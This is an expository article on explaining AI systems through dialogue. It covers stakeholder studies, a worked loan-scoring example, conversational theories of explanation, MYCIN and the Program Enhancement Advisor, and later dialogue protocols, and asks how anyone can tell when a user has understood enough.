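# Explaining AI systems through dialogue: co-design with operational users, and whether users can ask until they understand

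## What it means to explain an AI system through questions and answers

Explainable AI (XAI) research develops methods and interfaces meant to let people understand why an AI system produces its outputs. Most XAI methods produce one finished explanation for each output, such as a list of the inputs that most influenced it. A smaller body of work treats explanation as an exchange in which people ask about the system, get an answer, and ask again if the answer leaves them puzzled. Users of medical expert systems could do this in a limited way in the 1970s, and today people question language models in ordinary English about the models' own behaviour. Whether these exchanges lead to understanding is a separate question that is harder to settle.

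The exchange can happen at two points in a system's life. In co-design, developers and users decide together what the system does and how it explains itself, over repeated rounds before the first release and between later ones. In an explanation dialogue, a user questions the system while using it and can follow up on its answers over several turns. Co-design can change the system, including which questions it can answer, while a dialogue during use is limited to what the developers built in.

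### Who is asking

A developer builds or maintains the AI system or its explanations. An operational user, or frontline user, acts on the system's output as part of a job, such as nursing, analysis or loan approval. A decision subject is the person the decision is about, such as a loan applicant. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, sort these people by what they know. Developers know the technology well but the domain poorly, operational users know the domain well but the technology poorly, and decision subjects usually know little about either. The paper also includes auditors and compliance officers, who know a fair amount about both. This is a rough scheme for designers, and one person can hold several roles.

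Developers want explanations for testing and debugging, according to *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018), while users want help deciding whether and how to act on an output, and sometimes help justifying what they did. The paper counts people affected by a decision among the users, but there is good reason to treat them separately, because a loan officer can often overrule a score and the applicant can't. According to *GFGE* (2026), a developer may inspect the data or the model's structure, a domain expert may ask whether a prediction fits professional knowledge, and an affected person may ask why an outcome occurred or what could change it. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) cites studies in which explanations that didn't suit the reader led people to rely on a system inappropriately, even when the evidence behind the explanation was correct.

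In *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), 24 people with little or no experience of AI chose their own questions about an AI system. Half considered an algorithm that predicts job-seekers' prospects, and half considered a wristband that monitors older people's health. The group included job counsellors, care workers, a doctor, job-seekers and retirees. Each person could question a researcher in two 15-minute rounds, and then had to vote on whether to adopt the system. They asked 89 questions about how people would use the system and 69 about its background, including 18 about why anyone wanted to deploy it. They asked more questions about technical specifications (187), but many of those came only after the researchers handed out a list of sample questions. One counsellor wanted to know whether she could still get to know a job-seeker over several conversations.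 A care worker asked how quickly one could tell the wristband that a supposed fall was a false alarm.

Many questions about an AI system can't be answered by examining the model. Analysing a job-prediction algorithm, for example, won't show why an agency wanted it, so someone has to ask the people responsible, preferably while they can still change their plans.

Developers who skip that step have to guess what users need, and can guess wrong. Girmay and Möhrle (2025), in *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany*, showed 13 software providers four ways of explaining a warning about mastitis, an udder infection in cows, and asked which would suit farmers best. Six picked a set of rules that check each cow's readings against a healthy range. The 14 farmers in an earlier survey had most often favoured a time series of the individual cow's readings. Yet the farmers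 also gave the time series their lowest trust rating (a median of 2.5 out of 5, where the providers expected 4), and Girmay and Möhrle could not determine why. The samples are very small and the herd-management system was hypothetical, so the results show only that such gaps occur. Several farmers said they would rather switch between formats as the situation required.

That comes close to wanting a dialogue, and other professionals have explicitly asked for one. In *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022) interviewed 14 doctors and 12 policy researchers who used explanation software in their work. Of the 26, 25 disliked that they could not converse with an explanation, 24 that they could not follow up on it, and 24 that they had no idea how accurate it was. These users were unusually experienced. The interviews recorded what they wanted but did not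 test whether a dialogue would have helped.

### One refusal, three questions

A small invented example makes the difficulty concrete. A lender scores every applicant by one formula and approves anyone who reaches 50 points:

score = 20 + (monthly income − $2,000) / 100 − 10 × (number of missed payments)

An applicant earns $4,000 a month and has missed one payment. Her score starts at 20, rises by 20 for her income and falls by 10 for the missed payment. Her final score is 30, and the lender refuses her.

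Suppose she asks "why?" A popular kind of reply is feature importance, which measures how much each input pushed this prediction up or down. Here, income gets +20 and the missed payment gets −10. Both numbers are right, but only the missed payment's is negative, so she may well conclude that it decided the case.

The applicant can check whether the missed payment decided her refusal by asking "what if I had missed no payment?" A what-if explanation gives the output for a change that the user picks. Her score rises to 40, but the lender still refuses her, so the missed payment did not decide it. If she then asks "what income would be enough?", she needs a counterfactual explanation, which starts from the outcome she wants and gives a change to the input that would have produced it. With the missed payment still on her record, she would need $6,000 a month. All three answers are true, but someone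 who heard only the feature importances would probably try to fix the wrong thing.

The +20 also depends on a choice that the applicant never sees. It measures her income from $2,000, because the formula starts there. If we compare her instead with an approved applicant who earns $6,000, has never missed a payment and scores 60, she is 30 points behind him, 20 because of income and 10 because of the missed payment. Income then counts against her more than the missed payment does, although nothing about her or the formula has changed.

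Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the system computed. Every answer above is perfectly faithful, and anyone can check it by hand, which is seldom possible with explanations of large neural networks. One common tool, LIME, fits a simpler model to the real model's behaviour around a single case, and Preece and colleagues urge developers to make clear to users that such explanations are approximations. They also warn that many methods for scoring inputs are unstable or unreliable. A user can be misled by an unfaithful explanation or draw a false conclusion from a faithful one. The applicant made the second kind of mistake, which a more accurate explanation would not have prevented.

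*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) gives the usual definition of a counterfactual, the closest alternative input that yields a different outcome, and separates necessary from sufficient reasons. In the loan case, a raise to $6,000 is sufficient by itself. Some raise is also necessary, since even a clean record needs $5,000. But judging whether $6,000 with the missed payment or $5,000 without it is closer to the applicant's actual situation requires deciding how many dollars one missed payment is worth. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists this among several easily overlooked assumptions behind both counterfactuals and the "principal reasons" that US law obliges lenders to give. Another is that the recommended change matches something a person can do, but nobody can go back and make a payment on time. A third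 is that the model stays the same. If the lender raises the threshold to 60 next year, an applicant who has increased her income to $6,000 will be refused again.

The right explanation also depends on what the person wants to do with it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, discuss explanations that help people understand a decision, contest it, or alter a future one. The $6,000 figure is useful for altering the next decision, but to contest this one, the applicant would first want to know which records the lender used and whether they are correct.

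### Explanation as conversation

In *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*, the psychologist Hilton (1991) argued that every why-question contains an unspoken "rather than", which would explain why a single refusal needs so many answers. For example, "Why did the US drop the bomb?" could mean why it dropped an atomic bomb on Japan rather than fight on by conventional means. The answer then concerns the lives that would have been lost in an island-by-island campaign. The same question could also mean why the US bombed Japan in 1945 rather than North Korea in 1951, and then the answer concerns the fear of nuclear retaliation, which was absent in 1945.

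The applicant's "why?" is just as open. If she means "why me, when my neighbour also missed a payment and got the loan?", the answer is income. If she means "why did I score 30 when a colleague on the same salary scored 40?", the answer is the missed payment. A correct reply can still be useless to her if it ignores the comparison she has in mind. Hilton therefore treated the question and its answer as one unit of study.

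Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this argument into XAI after surveying more than 250 publications from the social sciences. An event has many causes, but people expect to hear only one or two. Which ones are worth mentioning depends on what the listener is comparing the event with and what she already believes, and the explainer often learns both only by talking with her. Explaining the causes to somebody is therefore a separate task from finding them. In Miller's account, a user can also ask a question by clicking on part of an image, and the system can reply by highlighting another part.

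In an experiment by Slugoski and colleagues, which Miller describes, participants read a police report about a young man charged with assault after a school fight. They then explained the assault to a partner who already knew about his character, the circumstances of the fight, or neither. Participants picked causes that they thought the partner didn't know. Work by Tetlock and Boettger suggests that saying too much can also mislead. Irrelevant facts about a student made people's predictions of his grades less extreme, apparently because they assumed that anything they heard must matter, so it may be a mistake to show a user every input to a model. These experiments tested how people reason about other people. Miller cites an argument that users will expect the same from machines because they assign human-like traits to them, but only trials with working systems can show how far that holds.

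If explanation is a conversation, it needs a stopping point. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, proposed that speakers try to establish, for each thing they say, the shared belief that the listener has understood it "well enough for current purposes". Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call this the grounding criterion, and call the joint work of reaching it grounding. People don't settle for silence but look for positive evidence of understanding, such as an "uh huh", steady attention, or a relevant reply. How much evidence they require depends on what is at stake. Callers to British directory enquiries repeated the telephone number back more than 70% of the time, because a nearly correct number is useless. By the same logic, an applicant deciding whether to reapply next month needs less evidence of understanding than a loan officer who must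 catch wrong refusals.

The grounding criterion, however, requires only that the participants believe the listener has understood what the speaker meant. The applicant who hears "+20 and −10" and nods has understood both numbers as intended but is still wrong about her case. Her mistake shows only if she asks something like "so without that missed payment I'd have got the loan?" and her partner notices the false premise. Clark and Brennan mention a father who teaches his five-year-old to play a game and keeps testing him long after the boy thinks he has got it. If software just waits for the next question, nobody tests the user's understanding in this way.

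### Three meanings of "enough"

A user may be said to have understood enough when she is satisfied with the explanation. Researchers measure explanation satisfaction by asking users to rate how clear, complete and useful an explanation was, on scales such as those from the explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Satisfaction is easy to measure and is usually why people stop asking, but it is a weak guide to what they know. In the study by Schmude and colleagues, only 4 of the 24 participants said before hearing any explanation that they did not understand the system well, and only 1 said so afterwards. Their confidence in their decisions also rose, yet the interviews showed that they had difficulty judging their own understanding. Psychologists call one form of this difficulty the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something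 works better than they do.

"Enough" can also mean that the user passes a test of understanding, for example by predicting the system's output or finding its errors. Miller cites the philosopher Michael Scriven, who held that repeating what one has heard proves little and that a fair test uses new questions. For the loan formula, a new question might be what score a person would get if they earned $5,000 and had missed two payments (the answer is 30). Douglas Walton, who studied the logic of dialogue, wanted the explainer to give such a test before ending the conversation. He also wanted a rule that lets the parties stop for practical reasons, so that the conversation doesn't continue forever. Other researchers have since derived a formal dialogue model from 398 recorded explanations.

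Or it can mean that the user acts well. For the applicant, that might be looking for a less strict lender rather than spending months trying to get the missed payment removed from her record. For the loan officer, it means accepting the right scores and overruling the wrong ones. Following the system's advice when it is wrong is called overreliance. Say a clerk types $4,000 for someone who earns $6,400 and has missed one payment. The correct score is 54, and the lender should approve. An officer who knows the formula by heart may still accept the refusal, while a colleague who has never seen the formula but always checks the payslip will catch the error. Good decisions don't prove understanding any more than satisfaction does. An applicant who remembers only "$6,000" can act on it with no idea how the lender scores anyone.

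## MYCIN and the Program Enhancement Advisor: expert systems that users could question

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system that advised doctors on infections. Expert systems apply rules taken from human specialists. A doctor answered MYCIN's questions about a patient, and the program identified the organisms probably causing the infection and recommended antibiotics. Before answering any question, the doctor could ask why the information mattered.

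*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN answered users' questions about its reasoning. Under one rule, an organism is *Neisseria* if it is round and gram-negative, meaning that it doesn't hold the dye in a standard laboratory stain. The conclusion has a certainty factor of 0.8, which expresses how strongly to believe it if both conditions definitely hold. Several rules could affect the same conclusion. In one consultation, the doctor had suggested *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3, and three rules then raised the total to 0.47, 0.55 and finally 0.74. When the user asked how MYCIN knew that the organism was *E. coli*, it listed the three rules and the doctor's suggestion.

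MYCIN reasoned backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked up every rule that could conclude something about the organism's identity and checked each rule's conditions. A condition it couldn't yet settle became a new goal, with rules of its own. If it had no rules for a fact, it asked the doctor. MYCIN recorded the search in a history tree, in which each node held one goal, the question or rules it had tried, and why any rule had failed.

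The team built all of MYCIN's rules from a library of 60 basic functions, each with an English template. MYCIN could therefore translate any rule into English, including one that an expert had added the day before, without anyone writing an explanation for it.

### From WHY to "You said so"

Scott and colleagues print an exchange that starts at question 15 of a consultation, where MYCIN prompts the doctor to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY instead of answering. MYCIN first displays its interpretation of her question, because "why" alone can mean several things. It then replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning that it grows with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, rule 37 supports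 the conclusion, with a certainty of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria.

The doctor types WHY again and moves one level up the history tree. MYCIN replies that the category will help identify the organism, which Rule 3 does by comparing the organism with known members of its category.

Every line of these replies has a number, so she can also ask about a single fact. She types HOW 1.3 to ask how MYCIN established the third fact in its first reply, which is about oxygen. Rule 27 had supported "facultative" with a certainty of 0.8 and "anaerobic" (unable to grow in oxygen) with 0.2, and MYCIN had accepted the value with the higher certainty. She then types HOW 1.1 to ask about the gram stain, and MYCIN replies "You said so" and refers her to question 11.

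WHY leads up towards the purpose of the consultation and ends at MYCIN's topmost goal. HOW leads down towards the evidence and ends at something the doctor typed in. "You said so" is a sensible place for the program to stop, since its only information about the patient came from her. The reply also shows her what to check, because if she misread the stain, much of the reasoning based on it is wrong. In the loan example, an officer who could ask HOW about the refused applicant's income would at least learn that a clerk had typed it.

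WHY and HOW worked only during the consultation. A separate question answerer, which doctors could also use afterwards, accepted questions typed in English. It replaced each word with a standard synonym from a dictionary of about 1,400 words, matched the result against about 50 patterns to find the type of question, and searched the rules or the history tree for the answer. When one user asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, the answer was that the only rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus required it to be round, and it was a rod. Much later, TalkToModel would turn typed questions into computations on a machine-learning model.

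The question answerer could also correct some questions that were based on a mistake. If a doctor asked why MYCIN hadn't concluded that an organism was *E. coli* when it had, the reply explained how MYCIN had reached that conclusion. The loan applicant who blamed her missed payment needed this kind of correction, but MYCIN could correct a mistake only if it was about MYCIN's own conclusions and appeared in the question.

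However, MYCIN did not interpret a question in the light of earlier ones, so users had to name the organism or culture in full each time. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, names this as one source of poor answers. Another was that MYCIN misinterpreted what users wanted to know. The team found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come earlier in the conversation.

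### Doctors who corrected the rules

According to the same history, MYCIN's explanations began with a RULE command that Edward Shortliffe added to help him find errors. It displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At the group's weekly meetings, members realised that showing the rule in English would give a doctor at least part of the reason MYCIN was asking a question. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added HOW.

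*Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program that let medical experts use such explanations to repair MYCIN without knowing how to program. In the paper's demonstration, MYCIN has named two organisms as likely causes of an infection. The expert objects that one of them, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, should not be on the list and that two others are missing. The expert lets TEIRESIAS guide the search for the error, which starts with *Pseudomonas*.

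TEIRESIAS shows the expert the rule responsible, which applied partly because MYCIN had not determined the organism's category. He replies that the rule is correct, but MYCIN should have been able to identify the category as Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS then displays two rules that could have established this category and marks the conditions that failed. He considers both rules correct and agrees that neither should have applied to this patient, so a rule must be missing. He types in a new rule with two conditions. TEIRESIAS wrongly interprets them as four, shows him its version in English, and lets him delete the extra ones.

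By this point the expert needs only one rule that yields one category for one patient, not a general account of blood infections. Davis argues that this makes it easier to state knowledge that nobody has put into words before. TEIRESIAS could also let the expert do the search himself. In *Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980), a draft chapter on the system, the expert uses the explanation facilities to track down a wrong identification.

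Davis had staged the error by deleting an existing rule, which he picked because restoring it would show many of the program's features. The demonstration therefore shows how the procedure works, but not how often experts could find errors that nobody had planted.

Still, doctors and experts could use the same explanations. A doctor with a patient could use HOW to decide whether to trust a conclusion, and an expert could use it to find the rule that needed changing. The expert was working as a developer, but could use TEIRESIAS only to add to what the program knew, not to change how it reasoned, because Davis assumed that MYCIN's general way of reasoning was sound and that experts could understand it.

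### What the rules left out

MYCIN's rules came from experts and were readable in English, so they looked like good teaching material. William Clancey, who helped design the question answerer, built a tutoring program called GUIDON on top of them. He recalls in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* that it was running by early 1979. He had expected to reuse MYCIN's explanations largely unchanged, but in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* he reports his surprise at how little they could do for a student.

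One of MYCIN's rules forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN contained only the age and the prohibition. A doctor who knows the reason can decide to break the rule and accept the blackened teeth when the infection may kill the child.

Asking WHY repeatedly did not bring a student closer to such reasons. In one consultation, MYCIN asks whether a patient is a compromised host, meaning someone whose defences against infection are weak. The student asks WHY three times, and MYCIN replies that it is determining first whether the patient is immunosuppressed, then whether he has received corticosteroids, and then which organisms are causing his meningitis. The last reply includes a rule that links steroids to three kinds of bacteria, but none of the replies explains that steroids impair the immune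 response, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. Another WHY would only produce a more general goal.

The rules also left out the strategy behind a diagnosis. MYCIN established that an infection was meningitis before it considered whether the meningitis was bacterial, because the people who wrote the rules had listed the conditions in that order. They had sensibly planned to go from the general to the specific, but they recorded only the order. When several rules bore on the same goal, MYCIN tried them by number, which reflected when people had entered them. A student who wondered why MYCIN brought up alcoholism before steroids might therefore look for a medical reason that didn't exist.

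A student could read a rule in full and still be misled. The rule about alcoholism includes the condition that the patient is over 17. This condition keeps MYCIN from asking whether a child is an alcoholic, but on the screen it looks just like the medical evidence beside it. Many certainty factors were also ambiguous. Clancey found that in rules about causes, the number generally combined the strength of the evidence with the importance of considering the disease when choosing a treatment. A doctor who read "strongly suggestive evidence" could not tell how much of the 0.8 reflected the evidence.

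All these answers were faithful, since they reported the rules MYCIN had used. The medical reasons were missing because MYCIN didn't use them. It diagnosed well without them, and so, apparently, do doctors most of the time. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often couldn't, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally went through. Clancey also thought that someone who always reasoned from the underlying causes would be slow at ordinary diagnosis. So MYCIN's explanations arguably suited a specialist who knew the medicine and only needed a reminder. But a student lacked that knowledge, and even a specialist would need the reasons in an unusual case. Clancey mentions a form of meningitis that appeared in the San Francisco Bay Area because freak winds had carried the organism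 there from the San Joaquin Valley. MYCIN had no rule for that, but people who understood how the disease spreads could work it out.

An explanation that includes the reasons for a rule has to stop somewhere. The explanation of the tetracycline rule could continue into the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone. Clancey argued that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches something they already understand. Most people are satisfied once they hear that the drug blackens teeth, because they already know why that is undesirable. The right stopping point therefore depends on what the listener knows, which MYCIN did not record.

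Clancey wrote a small program that tied MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule about alcoholism, it explained that alcoholics have weak defences and that organisms from the mouth and throat can get into their lungs. Clancey also rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which kept the strategy in separate rules, such as one for pursuing unusual causes. This required many hours with the original authors to work out what they had meant. Clancey (1981) notes in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that other people found the rules hard to modify, so the reasons missing from the rules had become a problem for developers as well as students.

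### An explainer that could try again

A group at the University of Southern California wanted developers to record such reasons from the start. Its framework for building expert systems, called Explainable Expert Systems, stored the goals and design decisions behind each program along with the program itself. DARPA sponsored the work. The final report, *Explainable Expert Systems*, covers easier maintenance as well as better explanations. Developers used the framework to build systems that diagnosed faults in a space station and in computer networks, and one that helped physicians prescribe treatment in cardiac intensive care.

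The first requirement in Moore and Paris's *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (1991) is fidelity, an early name for faithfulness. They wanted a system to build its explanations directly from the knowledge it uses to solve problems. If programmers write the text in advance, it may no longer be accurate after the program changes. MYCIN largely met this requirement because it produced its explanations by translating the rules it applied.

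It did much worse on another item in their list, answering follow-up questions and offering a different explanation if the first one failed. In MYCIN, a second WHY always meant "go up one level", so a doctor who typed it because she hadn't understood the first reply got an explanation of something else. *A Reactive Approach to Explanation* (Moore and Swartout, 1989) proposed a system that uses the user's reactions to decide what to explain next.

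They and Paris developed the idea in the Program Enhancement Advisor (PEA), which suggested improvements to LISP programs. *Exploiting User Feedback to Compensate for the Unreliability of User Models* (Moore and Paris, 1992) follows one dialogue in detail. The user says he wants his program to be easier to read and maintain. PEA advises him to replace the command (SETQ X 1) with (SETF X 1). Both store the number 1 in the variable X.

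When the user types "Why?", PEA treats this as a sign that he is not yet convinced and adopts the goal of persuading him. Each strategy in its library has a goal it can achieve, conditions for using it and smaller goals that it creates. One strategy for persuading someone is to show that the advice serves a purpose he already has. PEA finds six purposes behind its advice, two of which the user shares: improving the program and making it easier to maintain. It chooses the second because it is more specific. PEA then answers that SETF can assign a value to any "generalized variable", while SETQ works only for simple variables, and that it classifies a change towards more general commands as one that makes a program easier to maintain.

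PEA has no evidence that the user knows what a generalized variable is. In verbose mode, it would define the term immediately. In this dialogue it is in terse mode, so it uses the term without defining it and records in its plan for the answer the assumption that the user knows it.

The user types "Huh?", which doesn't tell PEA what confused him. It searches the plan, finds the assumption and sets out to explain the term. Three strategies are available. PEA could name the broader class that generalized variables belong to, start from simple variables and generalise, or give examples. To choose, it gives each strategy a score *s* on five criteria and multiplies each score by a weight *w* that the developers set by hand:

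total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ + w₅s₅

PEA compares the strategies by how much each would have to assume about the user, how many concepts he already knows it would use, how well it connects with the earlier dialogue, how specific it is and how long the text would be. None of the three strategies needs a new assumption. Starting from simple variables would use four familiar concepts, while each of the others would use two, so with everything else equal PEA starts from simple variables. It explains that a simple variable is a storage location named by a symbol, while a generalized variable is a storage location that any "access function" can name.

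The user types "Huh?" again. This time the plan contains no assumption that could explain the failure, so PEA treats the whole explanation as having failed. Its rule for this case is to try examples when a description hasn't worked, so it offers the two parts of a "cons", the pair from which LISP builds its lists. Before the dialogue, PEA had scanned the user's program and found the functions that pick out those parts, which suggested that he would recognise them.

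The published dialogue ends before showing whether the examples helped. PEA's diagnosis was also a guess, since the user might have been confused by the definition of a maintainable change, which is harder to understand than the term "generalized variable". No answer in the dialogue explains why more general commands make a program easier to maintain. PEA presents that as a definition, so a user who doubted it would be in roughly the same position as Clancey's students with the tetracycline rule.

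### Why rely on the user to object

Other researchers at the time were trying to produce the best answer at the first attempt using a user model, a stored description of what a particular user knows and wants. Moore and Paris thought this relied too heavily on the model. Writing a detailed one for every user takes far too long and is prone to error, and it was doubtful whether a program could build one automatically.

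Human advisers manage without such models. In a transcript that Moore collected, a student asks a teacher how to store the operators in a calculator program. The student mixes up two sets of numbers and later responds with only "oh" and "uh", and each time the teacher tries another approach. Without a complete picture of the student, the teacher cannot give the right explanation at the outset and relies on the student's reactions instead.

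PEA kept a rough user model. It assumed that everyone knew a few basic concepts and added whatever the user's own program suggested he knew. The model could be wrong, for example if he had copied a command without understanding it. If PEA had wrongly recorded that he knew about generalized variables, it would not have noted this knowledge as an assumption, and at the first "Huh?" it would have looked for another way to give the whole explanation. If it had found none, it would have shown him a menu of follow-up questions, including one about generalized variables, so he could still have got his answer, but later.

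The approach relies on users noticing that they are confused. A user who misunderstands an answer but feels satisfied with it won't type "Huh?", and PEA couldn't detect the misunderstanding. Its user model could record only which parts of the system's own knowledge the user shared, so it couldn't represent a false belief. Moore and Paris left the detection of misconceptions to others. They also suggested that if PEA explained a concept and the user asked nothing more, it could record that the user now knew it, though they wanted studies of what can be inferred from such behaviour. Clark and Brennan's work on grounding is a reason not to treat this silence as understanding.

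Alison Cawsey's tutoring system EDGE paused after every sentence so that the student could respond from a menu. Moore and Paris thought this suited a lesson with a fixed curriculum. In their view, a system that gives advice should not test users' understanding or elaborate unprompted, because users want a recommendation and will ask if they need more. The user then decides when an explanation is sufficient.

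Typed follow-up questions were difficult to handle because people mix references to the subject with references to the explanation. A person can easily answer "What did you mean by the second part?", but this was very hard for a program. In *Pointing*, Moore and Swartout (1990) therefore let users highlight the text that puzzled them. PEA then displayed a menu of the questions it could answer about that text at that point in the dialogue. It could do this only because its recorded plan showed what each piece of text was for. The menu also showed users what they could ask, which an empty input line does not, but it could offer only questions that the developers had provided for.

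### What nobody measured

The designers of these systems had some evidence that people wanted explanations. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* describes a survey of 200 physicians in which good explanations were the most important requirement for a medical advice program. This doesn't show that physicians would learn from the explanations. Researchers had formally evaluated how well MYCIN solved problems, but Scott and colleagues illustrated its answers with sample questions and didn't test what doctors understood afterwards.

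Moore and Paris likewise supported their design with worked examples and studies of human advice, and reported no trial with users. In *Participating in Explanatory Dialogues*, a largely favourable review of Moore's book on the subject, Cawsey (1995) criticised the "notable absence of any discussion of system evaluation", a weakness she said most people in the field shared, herself included. Moore had studied how people explain things to each other and assumed that software that adapts to its users in the same way would serve them better. Cawsey wanted studies comparing adaptive explanations with fixed ones. Without them, we can't tell whether a user who gets three explanations of a generalized variable learns more than one who reads a good definition at the start.

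It was also unclear whether people would ask for explanations. Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, found that studies disagreed about how often users want them. People asked for explanations throughout their conversations with each other but rarely when they used computers, even in experiments where a hidden person was playing the computer. Gilbert suggested that people may not expect helpful answers from a machine, that the strangeness of talking to one may discourage questions, or that most systems' explanations weren't worth asking for. Better explanations would remove only the last of these obstacles. If the others remained, users would seldom raise the objections that a system like PEA waits for before it tries a second explanation.

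## A dialogue model drawn from 398 recorded explanations

Moore and Paris designed PEA partly from transcripts of people giving advice. For *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Madumal, Miller and colleagues collected a much larger set, 398 explanation dialogues, and worked out which moves people make when they explain things, and in what order. They thought software could copy human explanation more easily than people could get used to an unfamiliar kind.

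Of the 398 dialogues, 145 came from Supreme Court transcripts, 118 from interviews by journalists, 85 from conversations with chatbots and 50 from question sessions on Reddit. The team counted six types of dialogue because it split the chatbot conversations by who was explaining and the interviews by which party stayed the same across transcripts.

The researchers used grounded theory, which builds a model from the data instead of testing an existing one. They labelled each passage by hand, for example as a "why" question, an explanation or a counter-argument, then grouped the labels and looked at how they were related. A typical dialogue had several "what" questions, explanations and acknowledgements. People also disputed what they were told, though not in the Reddit sessions and hardly ever in the chatbot conversations.

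From this the team derived a protocol, a set of rules for who may do what at each point. A dialogue starts when the questioner asks something or the explainer volunteers an explanation. After a question, the explainer can answer or ask what the questioner means. After an explanation, the questioner can acknowledge it, dispute it or ask a follow-up question, which stays on the same topic and calls for further explanation. A dispute opens an argument inside the explanation dialogue, in which the other party can concede, object or explain further. Afterwards, the two can return to the explanation or stop. A question on a new topic starts a new dialogue.

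A dialogue can end with the questioner's acknowledgement or with an explanation that the questioner doesn't reply to. An explanation was the most common last move in every type of dialogue except the Reddit sessions.

### The protocol in a board game

Madumal and colleagues tried the protocol on an online version of Ticket to Ride, a game in which players compete to build railway routes between cities and can block each other. A software agent tracked the opponent's eye movements, predicted where he would build next and advised the player in a chat window.

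One dialogue begins with the agent volunteering that the opponent is looking at the route from Duluth to Omaha and will try to extend it to Kansas City. The player then asks whether the opponent is going to Pittsburgh. The agent explains further that the opponent will try to connect Pittsburgh to Houston through Atlanta, a path he has looked at repeatedly. The player disputes this and says the opponent is going to El Paso. The agent concedes because the opponent is now looking at El Paso, and predicts a route there through Dallas. The argument and the dialogue end there. Every move follows the dialogue model's rules, but the exchange doesn't show whether the player knows how far to trust a prediction based on gaze.

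Fourteen players produced 101 dialogues, of which 96 followed the protocol. In the other five, players made moves in parallel, for example by asking a follow-up question and then starting an argument before the agent had answered. This is weaker support for the protocol than it looks, because a hidden researcher wrote the agent's messages and followed the protocol, so only the players could depart from it. The researcher also ended any dialogue in which a player made an illegal move. The study analysed only the sequence of moves, so it doesn't show whether anyone understood the predictions.

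### No more questions, or a passed examination

In *A new dialectical theory of explanation*, Walton (2004) defined a successful explanation as a transfer of understanding from one party to another. In his example, Arlene shows Bob how to use an unfamiliar office photocopier. Bob knows roughly how photocopiers work, so she only has to fill the gaps, such as how to make double-sided copies from one-sided originals. She learns where the gaps are from his questions. Walton also warned that people's confidence in their own understanding can be highly misleading.

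A later version of the theory, in *A dialogue system specification for explanation* (Walton, 2011), lets the parties switch to an examination that tests whether the transfer has succeeded. For example, Arlene might hand Bob a different document and ask him to copy it on both sides. In *Combining Explanation and Argumentation in Dialogue* (Bex and Walton, 2011), a dissatisfied questioner instead examines the explainer's account until it holds up or fails. This tests the explanation, but not whether the questioner has understood it.

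Madumal and colleagues compared their protocol with Bex and Walton's and found no separate stage in their data where the explainer examines the questioner's understanding. In their model, the questioner affirms that she has understood. They regard this as closer to natural conversation, but it may partly reflect their choice of recordings. Lawyers don't test whether Supreme Court justices have understood them, and people rarely test the journalists who interview them. The collection contains no lessons, where one would expect the explainer to check.

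Arioua and Croitoru (2015), in *Formalizing Explanatory Dialogues*, turned Walton's system into exact rules, including one for success. The system keeps a store *N* of everything the questioner has not yet understood. Asking for an explanation of a statement *p* adds it to the store, and declaring that one understands it takes it out:

request to explain *p*: *N* becomes *N* ∪ {*p*}

"I understand *p*": *N* becomes *N* \ {*p*}

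The explanation succeeds when *N* is empty. Arioua and Croitoru proved that the dialogue always ends if the explainer has a finite number of explanations, each of finite length. Their rules help it end by forbidding circular explanations, in which the explainer explains one puzzling statement with another that the questioner has already asked about.

The refused loan applicant shows how this rule can disagree with an examination. She asks why the lender refused her, and "refusal" goes into the store. The system replies that her score was too low. She asks why, which adds a second item, and the system lists how much her income and the missed payment contributed. She says she understands both answers, which empties the store, so under the rule the dialogue has succeeded. An examiner would then ask whether she would have got the loan with a clean record. She says yes, which is wrong because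 her score would still have been too low, so under the examination the explanation has to continue.

Arioua and Croitoru acknowledge that an empty store doesn't guarantee understanding, and their system leaves room for an examination. But the questioner can't reject an explanation after saying that she understood it. If the applicant later meets someone with her salary and a clean record whom the lender also refused, the dialogue rules don't let her take back her "I understand". Arioua and Croitoru adopted this restriction for simplicity, while noting that people can think they understand something when they don't.

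The rules can also disagree when a user passes the test but still has questions. A loan officer may calculate every score correctly and still want to know why one missed payment lowers a score as much as $1,000 of monthly income raises it. Whoever writes the test also has to know what the user needs the explanation for. Requiring both a passed test and no remaining questions would be safer, at least where a mistake has serious consequences. For routine advice, Moore and Paris were probably right that users wouldn't want a test.

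Later dialogue systems have mostly relied on users to say whether they understand. *Information-seeking dialogue for explainable artificial intelligence* illustrates its rules with a program that classifies beers. The user asks what bitterness means and why the beer isn't a stout or a porter, then requests an alternative explanation. The conversation ends when he says he now trusts the prediction, which he could say without understanding it.

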